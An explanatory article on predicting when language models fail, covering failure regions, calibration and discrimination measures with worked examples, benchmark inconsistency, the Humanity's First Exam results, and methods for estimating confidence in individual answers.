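# Predicting when a language model will fail: failure regions and calibrated uncertainty

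## What it means to predict a failure

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to written input. Predicting its failures means estimating, without knowing the correct answer, whether a particular output is wrong, which kinds of input lead to wrong outputs, or how often its outputs will be wrong once people rely on it. Human intuitions about difficulty are a poor guide to these failures. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) note in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for methods of predicting model errors, that success on hard questions or tasks does not guarantee success on easy ones, even within one domain.

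Much of the vocabulary comes from older fields. Weather forecasters worked out how to grade a stated probability, and software testers named the set of inputs on which a program breaks.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

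$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The random draw is called sampling. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the most probable tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable one.

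Suppose a question has a one-token answer and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.7. At temperature 1 the model will be right on about seven tries in ten, and at temperature 0 on every try. If the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.6, the model makes the same error every time at temperature 0 but is still right on about four tries in ten at temperature 1. Longer answers can vary more between tries, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next.

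In practice, some variation remains even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. At the 103rd, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The responses differed because computers round the numbers they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order changes with the number of requests a server is handling at once. When the company rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical.

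Both of those birthplaces are true, so an answer's text can change without its correctness changing. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in correctness. Repeated runs of one wording at temperature 0 differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. At temperature 0.7, the small model Qwen-3 8B was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Two answers to the same wording differed in correctness in 6.6% of cases, and two answers to different wordings with the same meaning differed in 17.2%. Rewording had a larger effect than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Answers to a single question can vary far more. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every sample of one question, which was picked for its unusually high variance.

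It makes sense, then, to think of each instance as having its own probability of success for a given model and settings. This limits prediction, because when the probability is close to one half, nobody can foresee the result of a single try, and the best possible forecast is "one half". When it is close to 0, the model fails almost every time, so the failure can be predicted. Such consistent errors do occur. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which used exam questions about a method of managing software projects, found that total scores barely changed between runs, and cautions that a model can behave consistently while misreading restrictive wording or failing on certain question formats.

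### Three questions about failure

People who ask whether a model's failures are predictable may have any of three questions in mind.

The question *Is this answer wrong?* concerns a single output. The evidence can be the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens, the confidence it states in words, or the agreement between several samples. An assessor, which is a separate predictor, can also estimate whether a given model will succeed on a given instance before the model answers. In both cases, the useful result is a probability for that one instance.

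Predicting which kinds of input a model will fail on requires a description of those inputs. A failure region is a set of inputs that can be described without seeing the answers, and on which the model errs much more often than it does overall. For example, contracts longer than fifty pages could be a failure region. The set of questions the model gets wrong doesn't qualify, because nobody can tell whether a new question belongs to it until someone has marked the answer.

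The term "failure region" comes from software testing. Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin (1991), in *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions*, credit Ammann and Knight with first describing such regions, and define one as the set of all inputs for which a single fault in a program causes a failure. An analyst who knows the fault can derive the region's boundary logically from three conditions: the input must make the program reach the faulty statement, the statement must produce a wrong internal value, and the wrong value must carry through to the output. A language model has no faulty line of code from which to start such a derivation, so investigators have to work out the boundary from observed errors. Its failure regions are also statistical, in that the model will get some instances inside a region right and some outside it wrong.

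A list of observed errors does not yet define a failure region. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for model weaknesses, groups the failures it finds into "failure modes", structured subsets on which the model fails consistently. Calculating an error rate requires both the failures and similar inputs that the model handled correctly. In a later step, *ProbeLLM* compares each cluster of failures with nearby successes to mark out where the weakness applies.

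*How often will the model fail in use?* asks for a rate, and the rate depends on what people send to the model as well as on the model. If inputs fall into groups $r$, each making up a share $w_r$ of the traffic and having an error rate $e_r$, then

$$\text{error rate in use} = \sum_r w_r\, e_r$$

A model might err on 40% of the inputs in one region and on 2% of all others. If the region makes up 5% of a test, the measured error rate is 3.9%. If it makes up 30% of an office's work, the same model will fail on 13.4% of that work. Finding the region is therefore not enough to predict the failure rate, which also depends on how often inputs from the region come up. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which searches for failing inputs to systems that predict how a simulated environment will develop, states that its collections of inputs do not estimate how common failures would be in deployment.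 Similarly, a correct forecast of the 13.4% rate would not tell the office which documents to check.

### Why an average benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of instances with a rule for marking the answers, and its usual result is accuracy, the share marked correct. Because accuracy is a single number for the whole set, we cannot tell from it which answers are wrong or whether the failures are concentrated in a particular region of inputs. It also depends on the benchmark's mixture of inputs, which may differ from the mixture in use.

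Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the loss with two self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often misses them at night. The other performs better on average, but its misses follow no pattern. The first system is safer despite its lower average, because a driver knows to take over at dusk but can't tell when to take over from the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same criticism of tests of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. They point out that an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random.

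A model's average score can stay steady while its results on individual questions change, because the changes largely cancel out. *Jais 3* (2026) ran each of its Arabic-centred models three times on every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. Similar averages can also hide differences that a user would notice. Faghih and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose average success across rewordings of the MMLU general-knowledge questions was within 0.1 points. The older version was 10.0 points more likely to be right on every one of five wordings, while the newer was 9.3 points more likely to be right on at least one. The benchmark result for a single question can mislead too. For the median model, the recorded result on 11.3% of MMLU questions differed from the model's result on most rewordings of the same question.

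### Calibration and discrimination

Judging a prediction of failure takes more care than judging an answer, because failures may be rare. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts the classic mistake. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct on 98.2% of the 2,803 occasions. But that rule would have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley had forecast. Likewise, if a model is right 98% of the time, someone who never predicts an error will be 98% accurate.

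Researchers ask for a confidence between 0 and 1 and examine its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. If confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

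$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $n_R$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers,

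$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W} \sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score combines both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

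Now let two models answer the same 100 questions, and let each get 80 right.

| Model | Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 95% | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| B | 35% | 25 | 8 | 17 |

Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE is 0. Its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

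Model B answers 96% of the questions in its upper bin correctly and 32% of those in its lower bin. These accuracies differ from its confidence by 0.01 and 0.03, so the ECE is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.015. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,224 of them, and 352 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,224 + 176) / 1,600 = 0.875. The squared differences between confidence and outcome add up to 8.35 over the 100 questions, so the Brier score is 0.0835.

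Model A has the better ECE because it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for spotting errors because they are all the same. A person with time to check 25 answers could check Model B's low-confidence ones and find 17 of its 20 errors. With Model A, they would have to pick answers at random and would find 5 errors on average. The Brier score, for which lower is better, correctly ranks Model B ahead. Model A scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, as would any model with 80% accuracy that gives 0.8 as its confidence for every question. Separating its answers into a strong and a weak group lowers Model B's score by 0.0768 from that level, and imperfect calibration raises it by 0.0003.

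A model can also rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated. Halving all of Model B's confidences leaves the AUROC at 0.875, because the order is the same, but raises the ECE to 0.40. A model with a low ECE can also have a failure region. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions concern a topic on which Model A gets only 8 right, and that it gets 72 of the other 80 right. Its stated 80% is far too high on that topic and somewhat too low elsewhere, but the ECE over the whole set is still 0.

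Real systems can also improve in calibration without improving in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on a set of general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models discriminated worse than earlier ones.

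### From weather forecasts to neural networks

Meteorologists met these problems first. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score to reward forecasters for stating what they believed. In an example with ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant 30% chance of rain would have scored 0.42, on an original scale that runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern one. Brier also described the problem that Model A has. A good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show that forecasts are useful, because one must also know how often they fall near the extremes. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler,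 1977) concluded from American results that forecasters could produce reliable probabilities.

Machine learning researchers adopted the same tests. Small neural networks of the early 2000s were typically well calibrated when choosing between two categories. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that larger, newer networks were more accurate but overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a five-layer network of an older design. They suggested that this happens because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

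Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number $T$ before applying the softmax formula given above. After training, one chooses $T$ on held-out examples so that the probabilities fit the true labels as well as possible. A $T$ above 1 makes extreme confidences less extreme. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. On a set of news articles, ECE fell less, from 8.0% to 4.1%.

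Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence with a single number, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong. With two classes, it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. The method also assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out examples. Inputs are out of distribution when they are unlike the data on which a model or predictor was fitted or tested. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration both worsened as inputs became less like the training data.

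## Why failures are hard to foresee

When people hand work to someone else, they can usually guess where it will go wrong. The hard parts are riskier than the easy parts, and a person who did a job well last week will probably do a similar one well today. Neither assumption is safe for language models, which can solve some very hard problems and fail at some trivial ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, call this irregular boundary between what a model can and can't do the "jagged frontier", a phrase they credit to the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy and to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on how AI affects consultants' work.

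### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the difficulty people have with a question predicts model errors. The study used 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. The questions covered sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams, finding the largest city within a given distance of another, science, and practical tasks such as alphabetizing a patient's drugs. For most kinds of question, the researchers chose a measurable property that tracks difficulty for people, such as the number of carries in a sum. They then used volunteers' estimates to put all the questions on one scale, the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail. The human sample was a modest 189 residents of the US and the UK, according to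 *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). Each model answered every question in 15 natural wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers.

The models' accuracy fell as difficulty on the human scale rose, and the correlation was high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. But almost no level of difficulty was low enough to make errors improbable. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. The one exception was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

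A model's accuracy can correlate strongly with human difficulty even if there is no level of difficulty at which the model is reliable. If a model gets 90% of the easiest questions right and 10% of the hardest, its accuracy follows human difficulty closely, but it still fails one easy question in ten. To delegate safely, a person needs accuracy to be closer to a step, with nearly every answer correct below some level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured how close each model came to such a step and found no clear improvement with size or post-training.

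Human checking did not make up for this either. In a second study, participants who judged whether model outputs were correct rarely accepted wrong answers on easy sums and on many anagrams, which are simple to verify. They often accepted wrong answers on the other tasks, even when they could see that the question was difficult.

These models are old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering. The best models of late 2026 answer the elementary prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly in 96% to 98% of single attempts. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the strongest models' errors on easy questions have clearly gone from common to rare, though not to zero.

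### Small changes in the question

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =". Later models in their study were more consistent across the 15 wordings, though pockets of variation remained at every level of difficulty. Newer models are more consistent still, though to differing degrees. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) counted a success only if a model followed every one of several slightly different versions of an instruction. Under this rule, GPT-5's success rate on word-count instructions fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, and the smaller Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

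Failures may be hard to foresee partly because models have been trained on the original wording of test questions. When *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded MMLU questions, the accuracy of six models dropped by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. It also found signs that 13.8% of the questions had leaked into training data, and accuracy dropped most in the subjects with the most leakage. A correct answer to a leaked question is therefore weak evidence that a model will correctly answer the next question on the same topic.

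Adding information to a problem can lower a model's accuracy more than rewording it does. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant detail to problems from a graduate economics exam and found that accuracy fell by 12.6 points on average. On problems that a model had solved at least half the time without the detail, it fell by 21.4 points. The drop was largest on problems that the models themselves rated as easy, so a tester who had tried only the original versions would have been least likely to expect failures on these problems.

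### More inputs than anyone can test

There are about $10^{200}$ ways to pair two numbers of up to 100 digits. Zhou and colleagues tested 3,142 of them. A random sample of that size is ample for estimating average accuracy, to within about two points, however many inputs exist. It is much less use for finding a small failure region. Suppose a model always fails on one particular kind of input, which makes up one request in 10,000. The chance that a random test of 1,000 requests contains even one of them is

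$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

Nine in ten such tests would miss the region completely. The same region would cause about 100 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day.

Many uses of language models have no benchmark. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails, and points out that nobody can build a new benchmark for every such job.

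Even when a test exists, mistakes in its answer key can hide a rare failure. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed wrong labels and ambiguous questions from a group of simple benchmarks. On most of the original benchmarks, these faulty questions accounted for most of the apparent errors. On one benchmark, removing them reduced the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9. Almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark, which the faulty questions had hidden.

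### Failures that move between versions

A list of known weaknesses applies to one version of a model. Two versions can have the same average score but differ on individual questions, as Faghih and colleagues found with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Different models can also share a product name. Zhou and colleagues, for example, treated the March and June 2023 builds of GPT-4 as separate models.

Old weaknesses may also return. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a fault that had seemed fixed. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement. A proper test would run an earlier version and the new one on the same questions, several times each, and count the questions whose answers went from reliably right to reliably wrong.

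### *Humanity's First Exam*

Google researchers published the exam on November 24, 2026, to measure how consistently models handle elementary tasks. Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts that showed new models making simple mistakes. They assembled 500 trial prompts from these and other public lists and sorted them into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. Then they wrote new "seed" prompts. In one, the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

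Each seed prompt in Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam had to test a single ability, be easy to explain and to solve without expertise, and make a model's failure look absurd. A model also had to have already failed it. The researchers ran each candidate four times on five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) and kept it only if at least one run gave a wrong answer. The exam has 544 prompts covering 20 abilities. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they form 136 families, each with a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. For each final seed, at least three of four human raters answered correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

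Eighteen models took the exam. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, which is better than the human raters did on the seeds. The consistency score is much stricter. A model passes a family only if it is right on four attempts at each of the four prompts, 16 answers in all. If it answers prompt $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

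$$P(\text{pass}) = p_1^4\,p_2^4\,p_3^4\,p_4^4$$

The top five models averaged 85.8% on this score. GPT-6.2 Astra was highest at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of families. But each of the top five solved every family at least once, so it had some ability even in the families it failed.

Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. Its score is inevitably lower when all 16 answers in a family must be right. If every answer had the same 97.8% chance of being right, independently of the others, Astra would pass $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of families. It actually passed 92.4%, so its errors cluster. Astra made an average of 0.35 errors per 16 answers, but only 7.6% of families contained any errors. A failed family therefore had about 4.6 errors on average, compared with about 1.2 if errors were scattered.

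Clustered failures are easier to predict, but how much easier depends on where the clusters lie. An average of 4.6 errors fits two patterns. One prompt in a failed family may go wrong on nearly every attempt because of its particular wording or picture, in which case success on the other three gives no warning. Or all four prompts may go wrong on about 29% of attempts, in which case the model is weak at the task itself and someone could describe that weakness in advance.

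Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the exam. Faisal reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. This suggests that prompts that depend on vision form a failure region, but confirming it would require the error rate on those prompts.

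The researchers selected seeds that had made models fail, so error rates on ordinary simple questions should be lower than on these. The selection may also have affected some developers' scores more than others, because only one of the five screening models came from OpenAI, whose models took the top two places on single tries. The exam is better evidence that strong models still make clustered errors on simple tasks than of how often users will encounter them.

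A single run can mislead about a model's reliability on whole jobs as well as on short questions. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 test of twelve models for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run.

### How well people predict a model's success

People decide which tasks to give a model, so their expectations determine which of its failures they encounter. Vafa and colleagues studied how those expectations form. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

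For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, the changes followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict from the text which pairs would change a belief, with an AUROC of 0.81. A baseline that used only whether the earlier question had been answered correctly reached 0.60.

This way of generalising can lead users to get more wrong answers from a better model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets only right answers. The same user sees the second model solve a hard problem, trusts it with all three subjects, and gets wrong answers in single-variable calculus.

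To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's beliefs, as estimated by BERT, with the actual answers of eight models. Their score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, $b$ is the person's belief that it will be right, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. An $\alpha$ of 1 suits someone who uses a model when at least 50% sure of it, and an $\alpha$ of 99 someone who waits until 99% sure. Dividing the average by its highest possible value puts the score between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

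| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes are serious, but the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the 99% threshold nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. That doubt was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a small gap for an estimate from 500 pairs of questions. Because of the division, a model also gets almost no credit at this threshold for making fewer mistakes. The figures suggest that people were slightly more trusting when GPT-4 was wrong than when other models were, not that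 GPT-4 would have given them more wrong answers. Newer models make the ranking obsolete, but the calculus example doesn't depend on any particular model.

People can also do badly when they forecast a model's performance directly. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), a game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, players predict how well GPT-4 will do on various questions. The penalty for each forecast is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the player gave to what actually happened. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 per question. On seven questions, what appears to be the average player's penalty on Carlini's results pages ranged from 0.94 to 2.39. Penalties that high come from confident forecasts that turn out wrong, and players would have done better on average by answering 50% each time.

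The players were volunteers, and Carlini looked for questions with surprising results, so the scores don't measure everyday judgement. The questions also concern GPT-4 as it was at launch, which has since been replaced, and Carlini warns that later models probably behave differently.

### Do failures disappear as models improve?

If models keep improving, failures may become too rare to need predicting. There is good evidence that models are improving. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months. The top models now answer nearly all of a set of prompts whose seeds had each caused at least one model to fail that spring. The range from 18.6% of families for the weakest model to 92.4% for the strongest also suggests that consistency tends to rise with general ability.

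Consistency does not rise in step with general ability, though. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads the general ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Faisal reports that Fable passed 73.7% of families on *Humanity's First Exam*, almost 19 points fewer than Astra. The two tests may have used different settings, but a buyer could not have inferred from the general ranking which model was more consistent. Researchers at Princeton found that AI agents' accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months while their reliability improved only a little.

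*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) goes further and argues that larger models are less reliable. The paper compares each model with a stronger one while the answer is being written. Larger models start with a knowledge gap up to 7 times smaller, but the deterioration within the answer grows by up to 39 times, as one invented detail leads to another. This result is a reason to test long answers separately from short ones. It does not overturn the broader trend, since the breakdown of errors by size covers only models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and such errors have little room to build up in short answers.

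Rarer failures are also harder for users to learn from. In Vafa and colleagues' data, people had an estimated 46% chance of revising a belief after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. As a model improves, its users see fewer wrong answers, which are the ones most likely to change their minds about where it can be trusted.

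## Measuring confidence in an answer already given

Users who rarely see a model fail need warnings about individual answers. Five kinds of evidence can provide these warnings. They differ in how much access to the model they require and how many times the model must run.

| Signal | Access to the model | Runs per question | Marked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | 1 | Only to calibrate it |
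| Verbalised confidence | Text only | 1 or 2 | None |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Usually 5 to 15 | None |
| Semantic entropy | Text, or token probabilities | About 10, plus comparisons of meaning | Only to calibrate it |
| Activation classifier | Internal activations | 1 | Several hundred |

Marked examples are questions on which someone has already judged the model's answers right or wrong.

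### The probability of the answer's tokens

A model computes token probabilities in order to write at all, so this signal adds almost no cost. On a multiple-choice question, a program reads the probabilities of the option letters and takes the chosen letter's share as the confidence. For a longer answer it could multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, but the product shrinks as the answer grows. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms over the $N$ tokens:

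$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

The probability of a particular wording can understate the model's confidence, because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, the model is 90% sure of Paris, but neither probability shows this on its own. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a comparison on long scientific answers, describes a partial remedy called claim-conditioned probability. This method sorts the most likely alternatives to each token by whether they keep or contradict the meaning, so a choice between synonyms need not lower the confidence.

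Raw token probabilities also tend to be too high. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested small open models on 7,731 facts. For each fact, a model scored one sentence per candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with Iran. The confidence of Google's Gemma 3 12B differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.193, measured with a variant of ECE that puts the same number of answers in each bin. Averaging confidence over five paraphrases of each sentence reduced the gap to 0.053. A paraphrase counted as zero if the model chose a different answer on it, so an answer chosen on three of five paraphrases, with 90% confidence each time, would get a confidence of 54%.

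Many users can't get all the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. For *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) could get only the 20 highest probabilities at each position from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none from Anthropic's Claude models.

Confidence is also harder to measure in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The working has usually settled the answer before the model states it, and most of the doubt lies earlier in the text. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared token probability with verbalised confidence in reasoning models and in models that answer directly. In four models that answered directly, token probability discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. In reasoning models, verbalised confidence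 did better in four of seven comparisons.

### Confidence stated in words

The simplest form of verbalised confidence is to ask the model for an answer and a percentage confidence in it. This works with any model that produces text, but the result depends on how one asks. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods that need no access to a model's internals. It used two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each dataset. The averages below cover the three datasets with free-form answers.

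| What the model states | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, five samples | ECE, one answer | ECE, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and its probability | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.235 | 0.121 |
| Two answers, each with a probability | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| Several answers with probabilities adding up to 1 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.141 | 0.086 |
| Hedging words, which a program converts to numbers | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.146 |

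Asking the model for rival answers improves calibration, perhaps because it then has to divide its confidence between them. Sampling five times and averaging the stated confidence improves calibration more. Some of the individual results behind the overall averages are very poor, though. Qwen3-4B correctly answered only 26% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and its ECE there was 0.64 when it stated one answer and one probability. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 91%.

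Models also tend to repeat the same few numbers. In one of Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, which leaves almost nothing to rank. Where token probabilities are available, a program can recover finer differences. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a decimal with "0." and then reads the probability $P(d)$ of each possible next digit:

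$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

A model that gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.4 would usually write 9. The formula gives $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.79$.

It is less clear what a stated confidence measures. Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and only afterwards told them to choose whether to give a user the answer or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness.

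A gap like this can arise even if confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level will have confidence that predicts abstention almost perfectly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the models that answered directly, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how likely the model is to stick to its answer, whether or not the answer is correct. A system should not treat high stated confidence and a decision not to abstain as two independent checks.

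Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, analysed 200 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers with fabricated facts or misused theorems had the highest average confidence, which was 76% even when the model rated its answer after finishing it. The comparison is somewhat circular, because this category's definition mentions confident fabrication and hedged answers went into a different category. Still, a user who relied on stated confidence would have accepted many of these answers.

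### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times at a temperature above 0 and count how often the answers agree. If 12 of 15 samples give the same answer, the agreement is 0.8. This majority-vote procedure, known as self-consistency, works without access to the model's probabilities but multiplies the computation needed to answer.

Counting matching answers is easy when they are numbers or option letters. For free text, a program must first determine which answers agree. It can use a smaller language model trained to detect whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, or it can compare numerical representations of the sentences. Wang and Zhang found that the first method generally worked better. Two answers may look similar overall but differ on the date or name that matters.

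In their comparison, the best method that relied on sampling alone averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on free-form questions, below the 0.825 for stated confidence averaged over five samples. Methods that combined several signals were strongest overall, though no method was best everywhere. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. The two best overall treat the sampled answers as a network and measure how closely they are connected. Results again varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering, so a buyer would have to compare methods on the intended work.

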